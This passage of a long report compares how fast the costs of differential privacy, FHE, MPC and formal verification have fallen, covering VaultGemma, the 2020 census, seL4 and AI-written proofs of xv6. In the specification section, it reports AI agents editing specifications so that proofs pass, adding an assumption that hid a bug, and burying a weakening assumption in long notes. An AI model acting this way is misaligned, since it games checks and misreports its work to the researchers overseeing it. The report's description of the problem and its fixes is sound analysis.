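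However, non-private networks had also improved. A network of the same design as De and colleagues' reaches about 95% accuracy without differential privacy, 14 points above their private result. The corresponding gap in 2016 was 13 points, so by this measure the accuracy lost to privacy did not shrink, even though private networks became more accurate.

Pretraining on public images had a much larger effect. At an epsilon of 1, it raised the accuracy De and colleagues achieved from 56.4% to about 95%, because the private photographs were needed only to adapt a network that could already recognise objects. ImageNet has over a million photographs, more than 20 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set.

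Another way to raise accuracy is to protect less of the data. The method in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* reaches 83% accuracy at an epsilon of 1 but protects only the images, not their labels. If the images were medical scans and the labels were diagnoses, the diagnoses would have no protection.

### Is public data really public?

Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini have objected to calling models private when only the last part of their training was private. The web text and pictures used for pretraining include personal information that people posted for another purpose, or that someone else posted without asking them, and a model can memorise it. They also argue that the usual benchmarks make pretraining look too useful. ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, whereas medical scans look little like photographs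 from the web. The largest pretrained models also often run only on their owners' servers, so users may have to hand over the data they hoped to protect.

*VaultGemma* (2025), a Google paper, similarly argues that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a language model memorised earlier, so calling the finished model private can give a false sense of security. The risk is greater when developers publish the weights, because attackers can then examine them directly.

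One reply is that differential privacy is meant to protect only a particular dataset. If a hospital uses it to fine-tune a public model on patient records, the guarantee for those patients holds regardless of what data the model was pretrained on. The pretrained model would also exist whether or not the hospital used it. Developers could reduce the remaining risk by pretraining on licensed text or on material whose authors had agreed to its use.

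These replies mostly address the complaint about the word "private", but they don't answer the one about benchmarks. Describing the guarantee accurately could also fix the first complaint. For the second, 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a hospital could train an equally good model on scans, and only tests on scans could settle that.

### Computing time and memory

Unlike noisy counts, private training can take a lot of extra computation and memory. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients, so the software doesn't have to compute each one separately. DP-SGD has to clip each training example's gradient before adding them up. In a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes four gigabytes at the usual precision, so storing a thousand would take four terabytes.

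Pranav Subramani, Nicholas Vadivelu and Kamath reported in 2021 that private training could be up to about a hundred times slower than ordinary training. Most of the overhead came from software that handled training examples inefficiently. With a compiler that processed many examples together, private training was nearly as fast as ordinary training in many cases.

In 2022, Xuechen Li and colleagues reduced the memory that private training needs. Clipping requires only the length of each gradient, which can often be calculated without writing out the gradient. Suppose a layer receives the inputs (3, 4) and its outputs have the errors (5, 12). The gradient consists of each input multiplied by each error, which gives 15, 36, 20 and 48, and its length is 65. Multiplying the length of the inputs, 5, by the length of the errors, 13, gives the same result. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000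 outputs, this shortcut uses 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The calculation is longer for text, but Li and colleagues trained language models privately with almost the same memory as ordinary training and modestly more time.

So the overhead factor per example has fallen from as much as 100 to not far above 1. Private training still takes a lot of computation, because it needs very large groups of examples to drown out the noise.

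### Private language models

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model, larger groups of examples and more training steps. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels, then used the results to predict the best settings for other computation budgets. Well-chosen settings achieved comparable accuracy and privacy with between a fifth and a hundredth of the computation that their baseline settings needed.

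The best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private model for the same amount of computation. More computation sometimes barely improved the private model unless the developers also had more data or accepted a larger epsilon. Adding GPUs can shorten the wait for an FHE result, but it can't always recover the accuracy lost to differential privacy.

Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, which has a billion weights and an epsilon of 2. When the company released it in 2025, it was the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. The team compared it with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2 from 2019, which is half as large again:

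| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The team concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This fairly summarizes the scores but omits how much more data and computation VaultGemma needed. GPT-2 was trained on about 40 gigabytes of text, or around ten billion tokens, while VaultGemma's dataset had 13 trillion, over a thousand times as many.

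VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps, each with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That comes to some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the dataset. Google trained the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on two trillion tokens. The models are about the same size, so VaultGemma used roughly 26 times as much computation, yet it scored far lower. The comparison slightly favors Gemma 3, because it also learned from the outputs of a larger model.

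VaultGemma's guarantee is also narrower than an epsilon of 2 may suggest. It covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately, so the limit for a short document that appears seven times is closer to an epsilon of 14. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages has practically no formal protection.

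In practice, the model seems to leak much less than these limits allow. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, while every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

Private training also seems to make the model less reliable on facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) reports the share of factual statements in each model's answers that were correct. For questions about AI, VaultGemma averaged 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. For science, it averaged 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 and well below Gemma 3's 50%. The paper still uses VaultGemma as its privately trained model, and no larger open successor seems to have appeared.

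### The 2020 census

Language models can be trained on trillions of tokens to compensate for noise, but a census has to describe places with few residents. For decades, the US Census Bureau had protected people's privacy partly by swapping the records of similar households in different areas. It adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census because faster computers and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous tables.

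The budget has to cover many tables. Each person counts towards the population of a block, a block group, a tract, a county, a state and the nation. Suppose the Bureau published ten tables at each of these six levels and divided a total epsilon of 1 equally among them. Each count would then be off by 60 people on average, more than the population of many blocks. With a total epsilon of 17, the average error would be 3.5 people. The real system divided its budget unequally and used a different kind of noise, but each added table still left less of the budget for the others.

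The Census Bureau released test versions based on the 2010 census, and users complained. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* recounts that they found significant distortions in small areas and in the figures for race and ethnicity. The Bureau improved the method but also raised epsilon repeatedly from the 4.5 used in its earlier test data. In April 2021, the Bureau's *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) presented a version with an epsilon of 12.2, close to the final level planned at the time. In June, the Census Bureau (2021) settled on 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing.

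Some of the error came from making the noisy numbers look plausible. Populations can't be negative, and the blocks in an area have to add up to its total. Suppose an area has ten empty blocks and one block of 100 people, and the noise averages three people in either direction. Half of the empty blocks get a negative count, which the software raises to zero, while the others keep their positive errors. The ten blocks gain about 15 people in total. If the area's total must still be 100, the large block has to lose 15, so the adjustment turns random noise into a systematic shift of people from the large block to the empty ones.

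Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found systematic errors in the April test data. The new method tended to undercount precincts that were mixed by race or party. They warned that districts drawn from such data would probably violate the requirement for equal populations. The Bureau's own research, summarised in *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data*, found that the method produced reliable statistics for all congressional and state legislative districts. The two findings are partly compatible, because errors in individual precincts can cancel out over a large district.

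In 2024, Kenny and colleagues used the 2010 census to compare differential privacy with swapping, the older method. The two were about equally accurate, and their errors were generally no larger than those from other sources, such as people the census missed. But the errors could be substantial for places with few inhabitants. By then, states across the country had drawn their voting districts with the noisy 2020 data, and Alabama's lawsuit against differential privacy had ended without stopping its use.

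### The ban on noise

In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to any new statistical product. The department prefers coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or merging areas. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban also covers swapping and that the published 2020 data will not change.

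The department's stated reason was accuracy. A spokesperson told NPR that the indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, Michigan Public, 2026). But the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing a method of protection does not remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The statistician who couldn't add noise to the hamlet's count of 12 might have to publish "fewer than 50", or merge the hamlet with its neighbours. Either figure would be correct, but neither would show how many people lived in the hamlet.

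The loss of detail could be large. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports officials' warning that the last redistricting data without noise came from the 1980 census. Those data had less detail on race, no figures for the voting-age population and block-level counts only in some areas. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find heavily coarsened data unusable.

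The ban is only weak evidence that the noise had made the data too inaccurate. Bureau officials offered anecdotes but no systematic research to support the ban, according to Jarosz and colleagues, who also cite leaked plans to drop race and ethnicity from the main census form, with the order given as a reason. Officials denied any political aim, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). A later administration could revoke the order before 2030, but the Bureau has already had to change its research plans for that year's census.

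### How weak is an affordable epsilon?

The Bureau's critics had also complained that the final epsilon was too large to protect anyone. The demographer Steven Ruggles, who had earlier warned about inaccurate data, told reporters that "inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless", according to News Center Maine. Ron Jarmin, then the Bureau's acting director, said in a statement that the settings struck the best balance between detailed statistics and privacy.

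One can translate epsilon into what an attacker might learn. Suppose the attacker starts out 1% sure of something about a single record. Ignoring δ, the guarantee limits how sure the published result can make them:

| Use | Epsilon | What counts as one record | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count with strong protection | 0.1 | a person | 1.1% |
| VaultGemma | 2 | 1,024 tokens | 7% |
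| Early census test data, people only | 4.0 | a person | 36% |
| Best CIFAR-10 result from scratch | 8 | an image | 97% |
| Final 2020 census data, people only | 17.14 | a person | over 99.999% |

An epsilon of 17.14 therefore rules out almost nothing by itself. The limit does assume the worst case, an attacker who knows everyone else's data and can make full use of every table. An attacker who looks at only one table faces a much smaller epsilon, because each table received only part of the privacy budget. Real attacks may fall far short of the limit, as they did with VaultGemma. But relying on that means trusting experiments with known attacks, and the main attraction of differential privacy was a proof that covers unknown attacks too.

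In De and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, weakening the privacy guarantee by raising epsilon from 1 to 8 increased accuracy by 25 points. Six years of research had increased it by only about eight points at a fixed epsilon of 8.

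## Formal verification: a price paid in expert labour

Differential privacy makes results less accurate, though more data can often make up for that. Formal verification doesn't change a program's results and need not slow it down, but it requires a proof, which for decades only a few specialists could write. Proving one small operating-system kernel correct took about nine times as much work as designing and writing it. In 2026, two researchers supervising AI agents completed a proof of similar scope in 102 days.

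### The larger of two numbers

A function can find the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, by returning a if a is greater than b, and b otherwise. Its specification could require the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them.

The proof has two cases. If a is greater than b, the function returns a, which meets all three requirements. If not, b is at least as large as a, and the function returns b, which also meets them. A person writes these steps in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean accepts them only if each one follows by the rules of logic. The proof covers every pair of 64-bit numbers, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion pairs a second.

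The checker cannot determine whether the specification is what people wanted. Without the third requirement, a function that always returns the largest number the computer can store would also pass. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives a realistic specification for compression software, which requires that compressing a file and then decompressing it return the original. This requirement is essential, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it.

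A proof also rests on assumptions about the machine. Suppose a function finds the larger of two numbers by subtracting b from a, then returning a if the difference is positive and b otherwise. This works for ordinary whole numbers, but a signed 8-bit number can only range from −128 to 127. If a is 100 and b is −100, the difference of 200 wraps around to −56, and the function returns −100. A proof based on numbers of unlimited size would have missed this bug.

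Verified programs can still have bugs in the parts that their proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to crash lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Over 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. Proof checkers can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one in Lean's kernel, though such bugs are rare because the core of a checker is small and many people rely on it.

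### seL4: 20 person-years for 8,700 lines

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first complete, general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the code that starts the machine.

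The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract states what each system call does, the second adds the data structures, and the third is the C code. The team proved that the second description permits only behaviour that the first permits, and that the C code does only what the second permits.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, if the kernel keeps its waiting tasks in a list with links in both directions, each backward link must point to the task before it. The team proved over 150 invariants, many of them interrelated. Every function has to preserve every invariant, so a new function needs checking against all the existing invariants, and a new invariant against all the existing functions.

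The labour factor depends on what one counts:

| What the count includes | Kernel, person-years | Proof, person-years | Labour factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including new proof tools | 2.2 | 20 | 10 |
| Only the work specific to seL4 | 2.2 | 11 | 6 |
| The team's estimate for a second kernel | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Klein and colleagues described the last case as taking only twice the effort of ordinary development. They based this on a standard formula, which estimated that a kernel of this size would take four person-years to develop, but they had written their own in about two.

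The seL4 team also compared the proof with conventional high-assurance development. An industry rule of thumb put certification at EAL6, one of the strictest levels of an international security standard, at $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4. That would cover the whole project, which the team counted as about 25 person-years, even if each person-year cost $3.5 million. The proof therefore looks much cheaper, and it gives stronger assurance about the code. However, a rule of thumb is a weak baseline, and a customer who legally needs a certificate would have to pay for that as well as the proof.

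The proof added little or nothing to the running time. A kernel of this type spends much of its time passing messages between programs, and sending one took seL4 224 processor cycles. A rival kernel took 756 cycles with ordinary C and 206 with hand-written assembly code, so seL4 took about 9% longer than the faster version. Earlier projects had much larger slowdowns. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA had to simplify its kernel so much for the proof that it became ten times slower, and a later German project, Verisoft, accepted a slowdown of about a hundred times.

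The 224 cycles came from an optimised message path that the team had not yet verified in 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, presents a proof of such a path. It also proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and an adaptation to another processor had found before verification began in earnest. Many were simple typos, but they could often crash the kernel or create security holes.

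Changing the kernel meant changing the proof. The effort depended much more on how many invariants a change affected than on how much code it involved:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines existing ones | one day to design and write | under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
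| Permissions to reply that work only once | under 5% of the code | about one person-year |

The single-use permissions took so much work because the kernel had to create and delete them as it ran, which broke several invariants about permissions in general. For software that changes every week, updating the proof is a bigger obstacle than writing it in the first place.

### Compilers, cryptography and the cloud

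Other projects reduced the labour by choosing their targets well. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires, and that one proof covers every program compiled with it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. Its creator, Xavier Leroy, reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq). The compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimisation level, partly because each optimisation in CompCert needs its own proof.

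In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers with millions of random programs. They found bugs in every compiler, but CompCert's were all in parts that the proof did not cover. In six processor-years of testing, they found no case in which the verified part compiled a program wrongly.

Cryptographic code is also well suited to formal verification, because it is short, rarely changes and already has an exact mathematical definition. HACL*, a library from 2017, has about 7,000 lines of C, which its developers generated from about 23,000 lines of code and proof. It ran about as fast as the best unverified C libraries, though hand-written assembly could still be faster. Fiat-Crypto, the source of the verified arithmetic in Chrome, is a code generator that its developers proved correct, so engineers can generate arithmetic for a new prime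 number without writing another proof.

Larger systems still took years of effort. IronFleet, a Microsoft project from 2015, verified two systems that run across several computers, with about 5,000 lines of code and 39,000 lines of proof. The work took 3.7 person-years, including developing the method. One of the systems reached less than half the peak speed of an unverified alternative.

A team at Amazon spent four years building a verified replacement for the software that decides whether to allow a request to the company's cloud. The new version went into service in 2024 and was three times as fast as the old one. The proof let the engineers optimise boldly in a system that handles a billion requests a second, where a small change in behaviour could lock customers out. The speedup doesn't show that proofs make software fast, because the comparison is between new code and old code.

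Proofs became shorter relative to code before AI tools, falling from about 23 lines of proof per line of code for seL4 to eight for IronFleet and three for HACL*, whose 23,000 lines include the program itself. Only part of this was progress, because cryptographic functions have far fewer invariants than a kernel, and IronFleet and HACL* used automated solvers that fill in many steps, so fewer steps appear as lines of proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification (2026)* still gives hand-written proofs as the main reason verified software is so rare.

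### Proofs written by AI agents

AI models are well suited to this work because the checker catches their mistakes. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model can try again. Kleppmann expected this to make verification much cheaper and bring it into the mainstream.

There was little evidence at the time. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that it could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In July 2025, a proof about a blockchain's payment rules still took four person-weeks, according to Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. The proof covered a model of the rules, not the code.

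The most detailed record of what changed in 2026 is Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel from MIT, where both work. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Unlike the original seL4 proof, theirs covers several processor cores running at once, the code that starts the machine and the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. It also covers sudden power cuts. One result is that if a user types "echo hello world", the screen can show only "hello world" or one of a few permitted errors.

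Developing the method and the proof took 102 days. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, that is less than 0.6 person-years, about a 36th of the 20 person-years that seL4 took. The comparison is rough because the seL4 team also proved that every system call finishes, while the xv6 theorem would still hold if the kernel froze and printed nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also leading experts on verified systems, so others would probably need longer.

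They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus rent for some cloud machines. This probably understates the cost of the computing. The agents read 174 billion tokens, nearly all of them text stored from earlier steps. At a hypothetical 50 cents per million tokens, rereading the stored text alone would have cost $86,000. That is still far less than 20 years of expert salaries.

Updating a proof after the code changes also became less work. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and each time the compiled kernel's addresses shifted, which broke proofs throughout the project. The median update took two prompts and 35 minutes of the agents' time. The longest took 12.2 hours because the specification had changed as well as the addresses.

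With agents doing the writing, the proof-to-code ratio no longer says much about labour:

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 20 |
| IronFleet, 2015 | 5,000 | 39,000 | 8 | 3.7 |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | under 0.6 |

An agent later translated the whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean in about half as many lines. Nobody has to read most of these lines, but longer proofs take longer to check. Checking the full Rocq version took 81 minutes.

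Companies have worked at a larger scale. In October 2026, Anthropic announced proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a joint project with the verification company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

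In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still can't read old messages. The agents' 6.5 million lines of proof apply to machine code for ARM processors, the kind in most phones.

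There is similar evidence from smaller projects. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software, including encryption and the protocol behind secure web connections. Supervising the agents took roughly a 20th to a 40th of the effort of comparable verification by hand. The proofs established full correctness for selected functions and, for the rest, only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows.

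Agents do not yet succeed every time. The benchmark *Vero (2026)* tests whether they can build whole verified programs. They proved everything in 82 runs, but in others they ran out of time or left the hardest requirements unproved. The successful runs contained about as much program code as the others but twice as much proof. When agents got stuck, they kept working on the proof and rarely rewrote the program to make it easier to verify, as the seL4 team had often done.

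### Has the bottleneck moved to the specification?

Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and modelling the system correctly. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but researchers who use AI agents to write proofs report the same problem. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) finds that agents tend to weaken the statement they have to prove, or add unjustified assumptions, if that gets the proof accepted. It recommends that human experts check every formal statement.

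In the xv6 project, when the researchers kept a function's specification and proof in one file, agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an assumption that hid a bug. Another proved that files survive a crash, but assumed that the machine restarts with a brand-new disk, so the proof did not cover the files already on the user's disk. The agent mentioned this assumption in a long list of details in its notes, and the researchers noticed it only when they asked whether any work was unfinished.

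People can prevent much of this by keeping the specification out of the agents' control. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved specifications into separate files. Chaudhuri and colleagues had people guide an agent in writing the specification, and their system then accepted only proofs of the approved version. Mistakes in the intermediate specifications also matter less than one might expect, because the proof of the final theorem depends on all the parts of xv6 fitting together. If one part guarantees too little, the proof of another part fails.

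People still have to read the final theorem and every definition it uses. For the xv6 console theorem, these take up 4,627 lines, plus a standard model of the processor more than four times as long. Reading them instead of the kernel therefore saves little reading, since the kernel has only 6,657 lines. For Signal, the trusted part is about 26,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, an invented but plausible rate for careful reading, reading it would take one person six and a half weeks.

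Specifications have not historically taken most of the labour. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the proof. If agents had written the proof without human labour, the labour factor would have fallen from ten to about 1.15. That figure is too low, because the team changed the specification some 300 times during the proof, and about half of those changes fixed real errors. Agents can also help correct specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich often gave them a rough specification to prove, expecting them to fail, because the failed proof showed where the specification was wrong.

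The researchers still found changing specifications to be the slowest part of the work. Each round took about an hour and usually revealed only one problem. The agents were also bad at inventing useful abstractions. Without guidance, they described the file system in terms of raw disk blocks, and could finish the proofs only after the researchers made them describe it in terms of files and directories.

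How much of a bottleneck this is depends on what people want to prove. Anthropic avoided the bottleneck by setting one simple requirement for every library: it must not crash, corrupt memory or fail its own built-in checks. Google's automated tests already looked for such failures, so Claude could turn them into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V computer. Most phones and PCs use other processors, so they run differently compiled code. A program that does nothing would also meet the requirement. Even so, memory errors cause many of the worst security holes, and proofs that rule them out could become routine fairly soon.

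Some programs already have a specification. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's decompression code follows the published standard for its format, and cryptographic functions have standards too. Most business software has no such document, and its requirements often stay unwritten until someone violates one. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if someone had thought to specify that the database must store users' data.

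## How fast the costs fell, why, and what limits them

Verifying a small operating-system kernel took about 36 times less labour in 2026 than in 2009. Refreshing one encrypted bit in FHE took a million times less computing time in 2025 than in 2011. These figures don't show that FHE improved more than formal verification, because the first measures people's working time and the second measures processor time, which falls partly because processors get faster. The table has two rows for MPC because its computing and its traffic have changed so differently.

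| What the row measures | First | Latest | Years | Total improvement | Per year | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE: time to refresh one bit | 30 min (2011) | 1.8 ms (2025) | 14 | 1,000,000-fold | 2.7-fold | One bit at a time, ordinary processors |
| SNARKs: overhead factor | up to 2.8 million (2013) | about 20,000 (2026) | 13 | 140-fold | 1.5-fold | Ordinary processors, but not the program |
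| MPC: time per garbled gate | 0.4 to 5 ms (2004) | 60 ns (2017) | 13 | 7,000- to 80,000-fold | 2.0- to 2.4-fold | Garbled circuits, machines close together |
| MPC: ciphertexts per AND gate | 4 (1980s) | 1.5 (2021) | about 35 | 2.7-fold | 1.03-fold | Two parties who follow the protocol |
| Differential privacy: accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 | 13 points (2016) | 14 points (2022) | 6 | none | none | An epsilon of 8, the same type of network with and without privacy |
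| Formal verification: labour to prove a small kernel | 20 person-years (2009) | under 0.6 (2026) | 17 | about 36-fold | 1.2-fold | Roughly the size of the kernel |

Only the FHE row and the first MPC row are roughly comparable. Both give the time for one tiny step on ordinary processors, so both include the gains from faster chips. The SNARK row is a ratio, so most of those gains cancel out. The other rows measure traffic, accuracy and labour, which cannot sensibly be converted into computing time.

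The rates of improvement also depend on the starting points. The factor of 2.8 million comes from the worst of Pinocchio's programs, and the easiest had a factor of 73. Thaler's 2022 estimate for general-purpose SNARKs was at least a million. A fall from a million to 20,000 in four years is a 2.7-fold improvement each year, not 1.5-fold. The MPC timings end in 2017, so they don't include any later gains. In the CIFAR-10 row, accuracy with privacy rose, but no faster than accuracy without it.

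### Where the gains came from

Thaler's article on zkVMs for a16z crypto distinguishes three sources of SNARK performance: the efficiency of the proof system, tailoring to one application, and engineering and hardware. The same division works for the other technologies with a fourth source added, weaker guarantees.

Even for a single release, it is hard to say exactly how much each source of improvement contributed, because the answer depends on which is counted first. According to a16z crypto, the elliptic-curve version of Jolt proves about one million cycles a second on a MacBook's processor and four million with the GPU, while the lattice version proves two million and ten million. Switching to the lattice version and adding the GPU therefore gives a tenfold gain. If the new cryptography is counted first, it accounts for a factor of 2 and the GPU for 5. If the GPU is counted first, it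 accounts for a factor of 4 and the cryptography for 2.5.

The largest falls came from better methods. Between 2011 and 2016, the time to refresh an encrypted bit fell about 35,000-fold, from 30 minutes to 52 milliseconds, while processors improved only slightly. In differential privacy, a better way of adding up privacy losses cut one model's epsilon, the bound on its privacy loss, more than sevenfold without changing the model. The fall in verification labour also came from a new method, AI agents, though AI companies had developed them mostly for other purposes.

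Tailoring a proof system to one task can make it much more efficient at that task. *Frontiers and Open Problems*, a textbook chapter, reports that a SHA-256 hash takes about 25,000 constraints in a traditional proof system and about 5,000 in Binius, which calculates directly with bits. The company behind Binius replaced it with Binius64 in September 2025 because the original design was too general for practical use. Bünz and colleagues found that Flock, which is even less general, proves SHA-256 over nine times as fast as Binius64. Rothblum puts the overhead of general zkVMs at 10,000 to 1,000,000 times native execution, while Succinct's *How Close Can Proving Get to Computing?* puts Flock's at about 250 times. On these figures, specialising in hashes reduces the overhead by a factor of 40 to 4,000, but it doesn't help someone who needs to prove a different program.

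Generality also has some advantages. A zkVM performs the same few instructions over and over. Jolt's developers at a16z crypto argued in 2025 that exploiting this repetition more than makes up for the overhead of imitating a processor. But in 2026 they called matching hand-tuned provers an impossible goal.

Engineering and hardware made many systems fast enough to use, but faster general-purpose chips alone do not lower an overhead factor, because they speed up the unprotected version too. If processors became four times faster at FHE's kind of arithmetic between 2011 and 2025, the millionfold gain would shrink to 250,000-fold, or 2.4-fold a year, excluding that speedup.

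A chip built to speed up the protection can lower the overhead factor, because it doesn't speed up the unprotected program. According to *ZK in the Cryptographic Landscape*, another chapter of the same textbook, FHE has an overhead of 1,000 to 10,000 times, and accelerators promising speedups of 100 to 1,000 times could reduce the 1,000 to between 1 and 10. As with Intel's Heracles, dividing the overhead by the speedup works only if both numbers refer to the same machine, and for language models they don't.

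Gains from weaker guarantees are the easiest to overlook, because the protection keeps the same name. The Census Bureau weakened its privacy guarantee for data about people by raising epsilon from 4.0 in early tests to 17.14. That change alone makes the average error 4.3 times smaller under the standard method for counts. Some SNARKs run at under 100 bits of security, and Park and colleagues' encrypted language model protects only the last 128 tokens of a prompt.

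Developers can also gain speed by relying on assumptions that fewer people have tested. The most extreme case is program obfuscation, which is not yet practical. It scrambles a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can understand it. Someone could then hand out a program that contains a secret key and uses it only under certain conditions. Buterin explains that perfect obfuscation is impossible, so cryptographers aim for a weaker guarantee, that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour produced a given scrambled version.

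Buterin (2026) writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the most conservative obfuscation designs would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design called diamond iO relies on "braver" assumptions. Buterin calls its run time "planetary" rather than "galactic", which is still infeasible. A third approach, local mixing, adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for equivalent ones. Breaking it would not require solving any well-studied mathematical problem, so confidence in it would have to come from years of failed attacks, as it did for hash functions. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls this "a wild and risky bet". The designers hope to use AI to fit three decades of attacks and repairs into a few years.

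### Learning curves and sudden steps

Two rules describe how the cost of many technologies falls. Under Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If the share is 20%, the second unit costs 80% as much as the first, the fourth costs 64%, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs 11%. Under a Moore-style trend, cost falls by a fixed share each year, however much people produce. Paying for early use therefore helps bring the price down under Wright's law, whereas waiting is enough under a Moore-style trend.

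Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these rules and four others in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from chemicals to transistors, and tested how well each rule predicted later costs from earlier data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore-style trends close behind. The two rules were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. If output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 11% a year, and both rules predict the same curve.

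These results are encouraging about forecasting in general, but people had produced all 62 technologies for years in recorded quantities. A technology that stayed too expensive to sell would never have entered the database. Software also has no obvious unit of output, since copying a program costs nothing.

Neither rule fits the FHE record well. If the cost falls 20% each time the total number of bootstraps doubles, a millionfold fall takes 62 doublings. Starting from the first bootstrap, that is over four quintillion bootstraps, far more than have ever been run. At 1.8 milliseconds each, they would take a million processor cores more than 250 years.

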